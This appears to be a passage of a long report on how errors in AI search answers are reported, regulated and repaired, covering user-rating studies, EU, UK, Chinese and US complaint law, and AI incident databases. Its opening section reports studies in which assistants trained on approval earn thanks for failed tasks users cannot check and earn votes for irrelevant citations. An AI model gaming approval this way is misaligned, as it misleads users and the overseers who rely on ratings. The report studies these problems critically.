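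Kongsilp also tried a customer service simulation in which customers couldn't check whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. The software interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that customers had thanked the assistant for. Even training on the true results lowered the overall score, so the misleading thanks weren't the only problem. But the 80% figure doesn't depend on how the training went. Someone who believes a wrong date in an Overview is in much the same position as those customers, and interpreting their reaction more accurately wouldn't help.

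The most direct evidence about search comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. They built a website where people asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI search systems and could vote for the better one. Over about seven weeks they collected more than 12,000 votes. People tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (coefficient 0.285), but irrelevant citations were too, almost as strongly (0.273). This is only a correlation, and the answers with irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. Still, a company that trained a search model on such votes could teach it to add links whether or not they supported the text. Oumi found many links in Overviews that didn't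 support the text, though there's no evidence that user ratings were the reason.

Three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons and, leaving out ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. Miroyan and colleagues point out that many questions have no single right answer and that only the user knows exactly what they wanted. This makes the votes a fair measure of preference, but it is also a reason not to treat them as a measure of accuracy.

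Real ratings can also reward answers that may harm the person giving them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showing a severe risk of distorted beliefs. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than usual to get a thumbs-up. The researchers mostly couldn't observe whether anyone was harmed, and some people may want to defer to a chatbot. Even so, a company that trained only on thumbs-ups would encourage such conversations.

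All of this assumes that people rate answers honestly, but some will give misleading feedback on purpose to change what a system says.

### Ten thumbs-ups and one thumbs-down

The same feedback can be valuable or harmful depending on how it is used. Suppose 1,000 people see an Overview with the wrong opening year for the museum, and only five know the right one. Of the 995 who believe the answer, 1%, or about ten, give it a thumbs-up. One of the five who know better gives it a thumbs-down and types in the correct year.

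If Google used these ratings as a reward, the ten thumbs-ups would outweigh the one thumbs-down and teach its model that this was a good answer. An employee who read the complaint and looked up the year would find the error. Collecting more ratings would make the error much easier to find, but it wouldn't improve the reward, because 100,000 views would produce about 1,000 thumbs-ups and 100 thumbs-downs, which is the same misleading ratio.

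The evidence supports using feedback to find faults, provided that each complaint is checked against a reliable source. A mistaken complaint then wastes a few minutes, whereas in training it could teach the model an error. Checking can be partly automated, but the results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues are a reason to give the checking model the complaint and the relevant web pages, rather than asking it which of two answers looks better.

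Confirmed errors could also make good tests for later models. Each test has a known answer, so flattery and extra links can't improve the score. Nobody seems to have published evidence that such tests stop errors from returning to a search engine. The tests would also miss errors that users don't notice.

Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the number of hearts users were predicted to give had a correlation of 0.95 with the number they actually gave. Han and colleagues reasonably suggest using such predictions to block a version that people would like less, alongside separate checks of safety and factual accuracy. But OpenAI's experience shows the danger of assuming that a version must be good because people like it.

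The case for using ratings directly as a reward is much weaker, at least for factual search answers. The better results came from more careful methods, such as paying workers to rate individual passages, training on the content of complaints, or filtering out bad examples as Airbnb did. Direct ratings seem best suited to matters of taste, such as whether an answer is too long. Even there, a company would need to limit how much the ratings count and check whether accuracy falls as approval rises.

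## What complaints to regulators achieve

Search companies mostly decide what to do with an error report, but some laws limit that choice. In the European Union, someone who objects to a false claim about themselves is entitled to a reply within a month. If the reply is unsatisfactory, they can complain to a public authority for free.

These rights look strong on paper. Yet there doesn't seem to be a public case in which an authority ordered a company to correct a false AI answer and the answer then changed. Regulators have done better at changing how companies handle complaints. The main laws are:

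| Law | Who can complain | Company's deadline | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | The person the answer is about | One month, or three for complex requests | Order correction, deletion or a ban; fine up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Anyone, about illegal content, if the service counts as a host | No fixed period | Order an end to the breach; fine up to 6% of turnover |
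| AI Act (EU) | Anyone, directly to the authority | None | Require changes to a system, or its withdrawal |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Users and people affected, about illegal content or content harmful to children | No fixed period | Order compliance; fine up to 10% of revenue |
| Generative AI rules (China) | The public | The company sets and publishes its own | Warn, order changes, suspend the service |

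### The right to accurate personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people. It requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 lets people demand a correction, and Article 17 lets them demand deletion in certain circumstances, such as when the company has no lawful basis for using the data. A company that refuses must give its reasons. While the company checks a disputed fact, the person can also ask it to restrict its use of the data, which for a search engine would probably mean temporarily suppressing the answer.

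It's much less clear what a correction means inside a language model. An employee can edit the date of birth field in a customer database, but a model has no such field because what it has learned is spread across billions of numbers. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that these models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to the system's output. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said later that year that whether a model contains personal data depends on the model.

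Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented claim counts as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. That test would probably favour most people who complain about search answers, because search engines present their answers as facts.

### Two complaints about ChatGPT

The best-known attempts to use these rights come from noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). The company's broader defence was that factual accuracy in these models "remains an area of active research", as quoted in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct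 it* (2024).

That was a fair description of the technology, and OpenAI could perhaps argue that blocking was the only reasonable step available. But blocking suppresses an answer without correcting it, and a filter that catches "When was she born?" could easily miss "How old is she?" or "What's her star sign?"

The complaint then moved slowly between authorities. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, shows that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation on 23 May 2024, less than a month after the filing. In June OpenAI replied to the complainant's request to see their data, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the Austrian authority decided that it wasn't solely responsible for the case. OpenAI had set up an Irish company that February, and under the GDPR the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead. The complaint reached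 a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed it, and was still pending late that year. The log doesn't record a correction to the date of birth.

The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included the real number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine.

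By then ChatGPT had stopped making the accusation. OpenAI had changed it to search the web when someone asks who a person is, and noyb itself attributes the correction to this change. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* quotes OpenAI's reply that the complaint concerned an older version without online search.

The serious falsehood disappeared before the complaint to the regulator, so the complaint can't have been the cause. It's also unclear how complete the repair was. noyb worries that the false information may still be in the model and could return if ChatGPT answered without searching. There's no report that this has happened.

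Ireland's regulator took over this case too, in June 2025. noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing. A ruling could now do little about the answer Holmen saw, but it could settle for future complaints whether blocking satisfies the duty of accuracy.

Ireland's caseload may be part of the problem. The Data Protection Commission (2026) received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than the year before. The EU has passed a regulation intended to speed up cross-border complaints. It will apply from about April 2027, 15 months after it came into force, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026).

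### What authorities have won without a ruling

Regulators have sometimes got results much faster by threatening a whole product. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and added age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). When the authority lifted the ban, it said that OpenAI now also let people request the deletion of inaccurate information, though the company maintained that it couldn't yet correct such information.

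The formal penalty achieved much less. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court suspended the decision four months later and annulled it on 18 March 2026. By then, no other European data protection authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, including Poland's, which had opened an investigation after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about invented biographical details.

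Canada's privacy commissioners have also investigated OpenAI. Dataconomy reports that the company intends to clarify how users can contest the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers about them. Like the Italian deletion form, this would help users complain, but their complaints may not succeed.

The ban worked because OpenAI was losing access to a country. But no authority is likely to shut down ChatGPT over one wrong date of birth, so this kind of pressure is better suited to general failings than to individual errors.

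### Why companies can't use these rights

The GDPR protects people, and its definition of personal data excludes information about companies. If Wolf River Electric were a European business, it couldn't use Article 16 to have a claim that the attorney general was suing it corrected. Its chief executive might be able to if the answer said that he personally faced charges. Sole traders are in a better position, because information about the business is often information about its owner.

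European companies therefore have to rely on other laws. The Munich publishers relied on German law protecting a company's reputation, and a Frankfurt court has said that false AI statements about a business can amount to anti-competitive obstruction. Companies usually need a lawyer for either kind of claim.

Neither a charity nor a patient can use the GDPR to correct misleading liver test results. The law doesn't cover the dead, so it wouldn't help correct Dick Drago's date of death. Of the errors described so far, GDPR rights best fit the false criminal accusations and don't apply to most of the others.

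### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, or DSA, is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Under Article 16, hosting services must let anyone report illegal content, decide on each report in a timely way, and tell the sender the outcome and how to challenge it.

The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user provided. Google's model writes AI Overviews, so they don't fit that definition well. Munich's regional court, LG München I, refused to give Overviews the DSA's protection for hosts and search engines. In July 2026 the commission that represents Germany's 14 state media authorities took a similar view of Overviews and the AI search company Perplexity. It treats their answers as the companies' own content, and Google plans to appeal, according to Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media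 law*.

If an AI Overview is Google's own speech, a person falsely accused of fraud in one might find it easier to sue Google. But the duty to process notices was written for other people's content, so Google could argue that it doesn't have to process that person's notice.

OpenAI has chosen to work within the DSA's system. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT Search among the services covered and says the accompanying data breaks down notices by category and gives median handling times in hours. Google publishes nothing comparable about errors in AI Overviews.

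OpenAI's data is about breaches of the law or its own terms. If OpenAI finds neither, it closes the report without further action, as it presumably would with a complaint about a wrong opening year for a museum. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page, gives the possible outcomes as removal, restriction or "other appropriate action", and only the last could include replacing a false statement with a true one. OpenAI also says it received no orders from EU governments under the DSA in 2025, so no authority used one to have a ChatGPT answer taken down that year.

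### Risk assessments and the complaints about Overviews

Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU can face stricter duties, as Google Search has since 2023. The European Commission added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, calling it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million EU users, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), and the new duties begin in January 2027.

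OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) lists harm to public security and to people's physical and mental well-being among these risks. Independent auditors will check OpenAI's compliance.

These duties can cover answers that are false but legal, such as the misleading Overview about liver tests, and in that respect they go further than Article 16. But a company can meet them with a general measure, and it doesn't owe the person who reported an error a correction or even a reply. It's also unsettled how far the duties cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web, which both of noyb's complaints seem to be about.

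Complaints about Overviews have so far focused on harms other than false answers. In September 2025 an alliance of German media and digital organisations complained to the Federal Network Agency, which coordinates DSA enforcement in Germany (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). The main worry was that websites were losing visitors. Italian newspaper publishers made a similar complaint to their own regulator, and five French groups have since added evidence to an EU investigation that could lead to a fine of 10% of Google's revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Publishers could regain their traffic without Google correcting any false answers.

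The German complaint may have had the side effect of making Overviews on political topics less common. When AlgorithmWatch, which took part in the complaint, searched for information about the German government in September, it got several Overviews that still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, months after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. In later tests, Overviews on political topics seemed harder to get. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says the complaint may have been the reason, but accepts that there could be another.

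That caution is right because AlgorithmWatch gives no before-and-after counts, and Google had said all along that it didn't want Overviews on political topics, so it may have been enforcing its own policy. Still, this is the closest thing to a DSA complaint that changed AI answers. If the complaint did have an effect, it was again to suppress answers.

The DSA may be more useful for finding out whether reports work. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest services to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch immediately asked for data on how many people still visit websites after seeing an Overview. Another group could use the same right to request Google's records of error reports and corrections. The authorities would have to accept that the request concerns a systemic risk, which seems plausible at least for health.

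### The AI Act's right to complain

Since 2 August 2026, Article 85 of the EU's AI Act has let any person or company complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks whether products are safe. Unlike the GDPR's right to complain, it is open to businesses and charities, and a complainant doesn't have to be the subject of the answer.

A complaint under Article 85 of the EU AI Act has to allege a breach of the Act, and a false answer usually isn't one. The Act's accuracy requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and ordinary web search isn't one of them. A complainant could more easily object that a company had failed to tell people they were dealing with AI, but Google already labels its AI Overviews. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to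 a decision on the answer.

Serious-incident reporting won't cover many wrong answers either. Article 73 requires companies to tell the authorities when a high-risk system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main high-risk rules until December 2027, but the delay makes little difference to search.

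The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, which could in principle cover a model used in search. If someone died after following an AI Overview's medical advice, the company might have to report it, but only if it learned of the death and connected it to the answer. The company would probably have no record of a patient who skipped a check-up because of a misleading blood test range.

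### Britain's two regulators

Britain's Online Safety Act requires search services to run a complaints procedure that is easy to use and leads to appropriate action. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the Act covers AI tools that search several websites, including those that add to the results of an existing search engine. The Act therefore seems to cover AI Overviews.

But the procedure is for content that is illegal or harmful to children, and illegal here means criminal. Defamation is a civil matter in Britain, so even a false accusation of a sexual offence would often fall outside the procedure. Ofcom also uses complaints to decide whether a company's systems are good enough, rather than ruling on each one. The disconnected eating disorder helpline that Common Sense Media found might be a better fit, because the Act has special duties for material that could harm children, although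 it wasn't written with wrong phone numbers in mind.

British data protection law is more useful for a false claim about a person. It contains much the same rights as the GDPR, and since June 2026 it has required companies to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days.

The Competition and Markets Authority has had a more visible effect. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, and lets the regulator impose rules on how Google treats other businesses. In January 2026 the regulator proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of Google's AI features, and that Google should have a proper process for complaints about ranking.

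Later that year, Google introduced its opt-out switch and a way to appeal rankings in Britain. The appeal route is fairly good evidence that the regulator made a difference, since Google apparently doesn't offer it elsewhere. But neither measure corrects a false answer. An owner whose page Google has misread can withdraw the page, but the model may generate the same claim from another source.

### China's published handling times

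China has the most direct rule on complaints. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 15 requires providers to set up a convenient complaints channel, publish their procedures and response times, handle complaints promptly and report the result back. Users can then at least compare a provider's actual response time with the one it published.

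The draft published that April was tougher. It would have required providers to filter rule-breaking content that users reported and, within three months, stop the model from generating it again by retraining or similar means. This was an unusual attempt to prevent recurrence by law. The final version dropped the deadline but still requires providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, improve the model and report the matter to the authorities.

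The three-month limit was probably unrealistic in 2023, given that OpenAI was saying it couldn't correct a date of birth. There doesn't seem to be a public audit of whether Chinese companies meet their published times or whether answers improve afterwards.

The Chinese rules also show why a fast complaints system isn't always good for accuracy. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines state power. If someone complains about an accurate but politically sensitive answer, the provider has a strong reason to remove it.

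### Why Americans go to court

The United States has no general federal law that gives people a right to correct what a company says about them. California comes closest by letting residents ask larger businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. The business normally has 45 days to respond. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. But the law exempts much publicly available information, and its application to a crime that a model has invented is uncertain.

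The remaining option is to sue, as Wolf River Electric and Robby Starbuck did. Lawsuits are expensive, and a public figure has to prove actual malice. But a plaintiff whose case gets far enough can obtain internal documents and damages, and the company can't end the case on its own.

Europeans may also do better in court if they can afford it. The Munich publishers got an injunction 115 days after their lawyers' first letter, while Holmen's free complaint was unresolved after 20 months. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the publishers used an urgent procedure and their ruling is preliminary. Still, someone who needs an answer changed this year has little reason to rely on a data protection complaint alone.

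### Whether the law should set a deadline

The argument for mandatory response times is that a company currently faces almost no consequences for not replying. Google took 22 days to ask the Munich publishers for more information, and it doesn't promise most users a reply. A deadline would require someone at the company to make a decision and record it. Complainants would know when to take the next step, and regulators could compare companies.

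The main objection is that removing an answer is the cheapest way to meet a deadline. Suppose a company faces a €10,000 fine for leaving a false claim up too long and no penalty for taking down a true one. Even if there's a 1% chance that a complaint is right, ignoring it has an expected cost of €100. That is far more than the company earns from showing one Overview, so it would rationally remove 99 accurate answers to avoid showing one false one.

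From 2018, a German law gave social networks 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and generally seven days to remove other illegal posts, with fines of up to €50 million. By their own reports for the first half of that year, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under the law and Twitter about 11%. So the companies didn't delete everything people reported, but these figures don't show how many of the deleted posts were legal, which is what critics were worried about.

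Google's experience with the European "right to be forgotten" also suggests that a search engine can handle complaints in bulk without granting them all. Since 2014 people have been able to ask Google to remove certain links from searches for their names, and it has refused to remove roughly half of the links it has considered.

Removing too many AI answers also does less harm than removing too many social media posts, because suppressing an Overview leaves the underlying pages in the search results, whereas deleting a post silences its author. A customer might still miss a scam warning that is now further down the page, but this harm is small enough to justify some deadlines.

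The safest kind of deadline would require the company to make a decision and give reasons. It would penalise late decisions, but not refusals that later turn out to be wrong. The GDPR's one-month limit already works roughly like this for requests from individuals. For a serious accusation, the limit could be a few days, and the company would have to suppress an unsupported claim in the meantime. Other complainants could get a reply within a month stating whether the company had corrected the answer, suppressed it or left it alone. Anyone could then check a reported correction by searching again.

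## What incident databases record and whether they lead to repairs

Companies publish almost nothing about what happens to error reports. Incident databases, which publicly record harm or near-harm from AI systems, could show outsiders how often complaints succeed if each record included the date someone told the company, the company's reply and the date of any repair. The two main databases contain very little of this information, mostly because both depend on news stories.

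### How an error becomes a record

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Anyone can submit a public source, usually a news article, through a web form. An editor then attaches it to an existing incident or writes a new record with a description of about 500 characters. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence.

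The harm requirement excludes most search errors. A wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually an "issue" or a product error, so the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum wouldn't normally qualify, even if Google had ignored many reports about it. The database does include the case of an Idaho hunter who was reportedly cited for hunting a day early after relying on an AI search answer that drew on a failed proposal to change the rules.

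The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and almost fully automated database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry groups news articles about the same event. Language models from OpenAI then sort the events into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. They also write a title, summary and labels based on three of the articles. The software keeps adding articles for four days, and the OECD doesn't independently verify any of them.

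The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,489 entries in October 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database (AIID). But its entries include some things few people would call an accident, such as public opposition to a planned data centre in Nova Scotia, which is listed as a hazard. The OECD fairly describes the monitor on its front page as a "media discourse monitor".

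AIAAIC, a third database, works much like the AIID but also collects controversies.

### One false accusation in two databases

Both databases cover Ashley MacIsaac, the fiddler whom an AI Overview falsely called a sex offender. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1316* is based on a single Globe and Mail article about his cancelled concert. Its description includes Google's later amendment of the search results, which is more detail than many records have. But it doesn't include the date of the change, the new text, or who told Google about the error. In August 2026, six months after MacIsaac sued, the record still didn't include the lawsuit.

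*Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, an entry in the OECD's monitor, covers only the lawsuit. It has labels for the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, whom it classes as "Consumers" even though the plaintiff is a musician who lost a booking. It has no field for a complaint to the company, a reply or a repair.

The other entries on well-known cases have the same gap. The articles they link to may contain more, but a researcher would have to read them one by one.

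| OECD entry | What the summary covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MacIsaac | Lawsuit and cancelled concert | Google's statement to the press; the false summary's disappearance |
| Munich publishers | Ruling and injunction | The lawyers' letter, Google's replies, the corrected Overview |
| Starbuck | Ruling that lets the case proceed | His posts from 2023, emails with an employee, letters in 2025 |
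| Health Overviews | The Guardian's findings | The charities' earlier report; Google's removal of two Overviews |

The OECD's entry on the Munich case, *German Court Holds Google Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content*, omits one of the few known instances of Google replacing a false statement with a true one. Someone relying on the monitor would therefore judge Google's handling of complaints in that case too harshly.

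Automation has also introduced a mistake into the OECD's database of AI errors. *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods*, an entry written by a language model, presents as fact that "millions of users" saw the false statements about Robby Starbuck. The figure in his lawsuit came from Google's own AI, which may have made it up.

The four-day limit probably explains why some repairs are missing. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) is dated 2 January. The Guardian reported Google's removals nine days later, but in early December the entry still described the harm as "realized and ongoing". The monitor can record quick repairs. In August 2026, after vandals edited the Wikipedia page of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Google falsely reported that he had died. The summary in OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of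 OpenAI CEO* (2026) includes the correction by Google and Wikipedia.

If this is typical, the monitor will tend to record fast repairs and miss slow ones. The slow ones matter more for judging complaints, because in those cases someone had to keep asking.

### What "Responded" means

The AI Incident Database (AIID) comes closer to tracking repairs because it labels some records "Responded". Its *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* defines a response as an official public statement from the company involved. The statement should typically explain what happened, why, and what the company is doing to fix the problem and keep it from happening again.

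Few responses meet this definition. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and found that only 48 had a tagged response. Those 48 had 163 tagged reports between them, but only five were official statements that met the definition. (The paper also gives the total as 64, but 163 fits its percentages.) Most of the rest were reactions from other people, such as victims and legislators, or quotes that journalists had obtained from the company. None of the five official statements gave details of what the companies had learned or would do differently.

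Search errors show the same problem. After an Air India crash in June 2025, an AI Overview misidentified the Boeing aircraft as an Airbus. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1097* has the "Responded" label, but the response is an Ars Technica article. BGR's *Google AI Overviews Strike Again Following The Fatal Air India Crash* quotes Google's statement to Ars Technica that the answer was "no longer showing" and that Google uses such examples to update its systems. The label on the glue-on-pizza record, *Incident 693*, is likewise based on a New York Times article about Google scaling back the feature.

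MacIsaac's record has no label, although Google made a similar statement about his case and changed the results. So a missing label is poor evidence that a company did nothing.

The label may soon be even less useful for this purpose. Atherton and McGregor's guide, which took effect in October 2026, defines a response as any concrete action taken because of the incident, including action by a court or the victim. MacIsaac's lawsuit would apparently count as a response. The definition matches how editors were already using the label and makes sense for a general archive. The guide also lists corrections as one type of response and lets editors note their dates, but these notes are optional.

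### Whether an entry has ever caused a repair

In the Air India case, the database couldn't have prompted the repair, because the article behind the record already included Google's statement that the answer was gone. Google had also already made the changes reported in the New York Times article in the glue record. We should expect this of a database that collects press coverage, because a journalist has usually asked the company for comment by the time an editor writes a record.

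An entry could still help prevent later errors. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the AIID aims to make similar incidents less likely to recur. Richards and colleagues cite researchers who have used its records to classify software bugs and other kinds of failure. But they also describe a common criticism, that news articles rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to avoid the same mistake. In MacIsaac's record, the false summary is put down to mistaken identity. An engineer would want to know whether the system retrieved a page about the wrong man or combined pages about two different men, and only Google could find that out.

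An engineer at Google may have read one of these records and changed something because of it. Companies have little reason to announce such changes, so the databases could have more influence than outsiders can see. The same is true of the thumbs-down button, but that possibility isn't a good reason to assume that either leads to repairs.

### Which errors get in

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

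A patient who skips a check-up after reading a misleading Overview about liver tests could never find out that anything was wrong, in which case the incident would fail at the first filter. If the patient does fall ill, a doctor may not connect the illness to a search from two years earlier, and by then nobody could reproduce the answer. The liver Overview entered the monitor only because a charity recognised the error and a national newspaper wrote about it.

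Other studies find similar biases:

- *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.
- In an analysis of AIAAIC, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of incidents were from the United States.
- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every account came from someone else, such as a journalist or a regulator, and never from the child.

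Changes in the number of records over time are hard to interpret too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that more public attention to AI produces more records, while failures that have become routine may get less coverage. In May 2024 an absurd AI Overview made international news. Equally absurd ones today might go unreported, and the drop in records would look like an improvement in search.

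Richards and colleagues advise against using the number of articles in a record to measure how serious the error was, because the number depends heavily on the person submitting them. One prolific contributor reported stopping when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out. The glue record has seven articles and MacIsaac's has one, although his case did far more damage to an identifiable person.

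### The case for recording patterns

Defenders of the databases can reply that they were never meant to repair individual answers. The OECD presents its monitor as an evidence base for policy. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks which of them are getting more attention. This can help show where policy is needed, much as road accident statistics can show which junction needs a traffic light.

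This defence is reasonable, and errors that recur in search test it well. In August 2025 a man looking for Royal Caribbean's customer service number reportedly found a scammer's number in an AI Overview, called it and lost $768. According to the AIID's record, the same number appeared in ChatGPT's answers, and scammers had also linked it to Disney and Princess cruises. A report sent to Google would not have revealed that ChatGPT had the same fault. The record on the Idaho hunter is similarly useful because it includes warnings about AI errors from wildlife agencies in three other states.

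However, finding such patterns takes a lot of reading. The AIID's machine-made labels put the pizza, Air India and MacIsaac cases in one category, "False or misleading information", even though the three errors probably need different repairs. The first came from a joke on a forum, the second from confusing two manufacturers and the third from confusing two people.

The MacIsaac page also lists three incidents as similar, which software chose by comparing text. One, about defamation through autocomplete in 2011, is a good match. The others are about an employee dismissed by a computer program and a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car. The list omits the Munich case, which is much closer. A user could find the Munich case on the AI Incident Database page for Google AI Overviews, but not the glue case, because nobody has tagged that record with the product's name.

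Counting entries in the OECD's monitor would be worse. It has one entry for the scam numbers, OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), and another dated the next day, OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), which combines them with an unrelated complaint about website traffic. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026) counts all of Oumi's study as a single incident. When a German media regulator followed the Munich court in treating Overviews as Google's own content, the monitor added a new incident (OECD's *German Regulator Holds Google and Perplexity AI Liable for Misinformation* (2026)). The AIID's rules are better here because they treat a regulator's later response to an event as part of the original incident.

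Incident databases can show that a type of error exists, and sometimes that it affects several companies, but not whether it is becoming more common or came back after a repair.

### Connecting records to repairs

Several proposals would bring the companies into the process earlier. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues call for standard reports of flaws in general-purpose AI, company programmes to receive them, and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith. They also call for shared infrastructure to pass a report to everyone affected, so that one report about the scam hotline could reach both Google and OpenAI.

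Software security is the model for this, and it partly inspired the AIID. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. A researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the software's maker first, and the maker releases an update. Anyone can then install the new version and check that the old attack fails. Checking a fix is much harder with a search engine, because AI Overviews have no public version number and a single search without the error is weak evidence that it was fixed.

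Aviation has a more demanding system. The US National Transportation Safety Board sends specialists to investigate accidents, publishes their findings, and tracks whether the people responsible have carried out its recommendations. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a similar agency to investigate AI incidents and make safety recommendations, along with a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. An investigation would be worthwhile if someone died after following an Overview's medical advice, but excessive if an Overview got a museum's opening year wrong.

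A simpler record would be enough for most harmful search errors. It could include the exact query, the false text, the dates the company received and acknowledged the report, and a status such as disputed, suppressed, corrected or returned. The "disputed" status would be necessary because some complaints are wrong.

The AIID could try part of this without a new law or help from Google. Its page for AI Overviews lists at least eight incidents. Searching 20 times for each would take 160 searches, which one editor could do in a day or two. The results would fit in the optional notes. The main obstacle is that MacIsaac's record, for one, doesn't include the query that produced the false answer. Editors would need to start asking for the query when someone submits a case.
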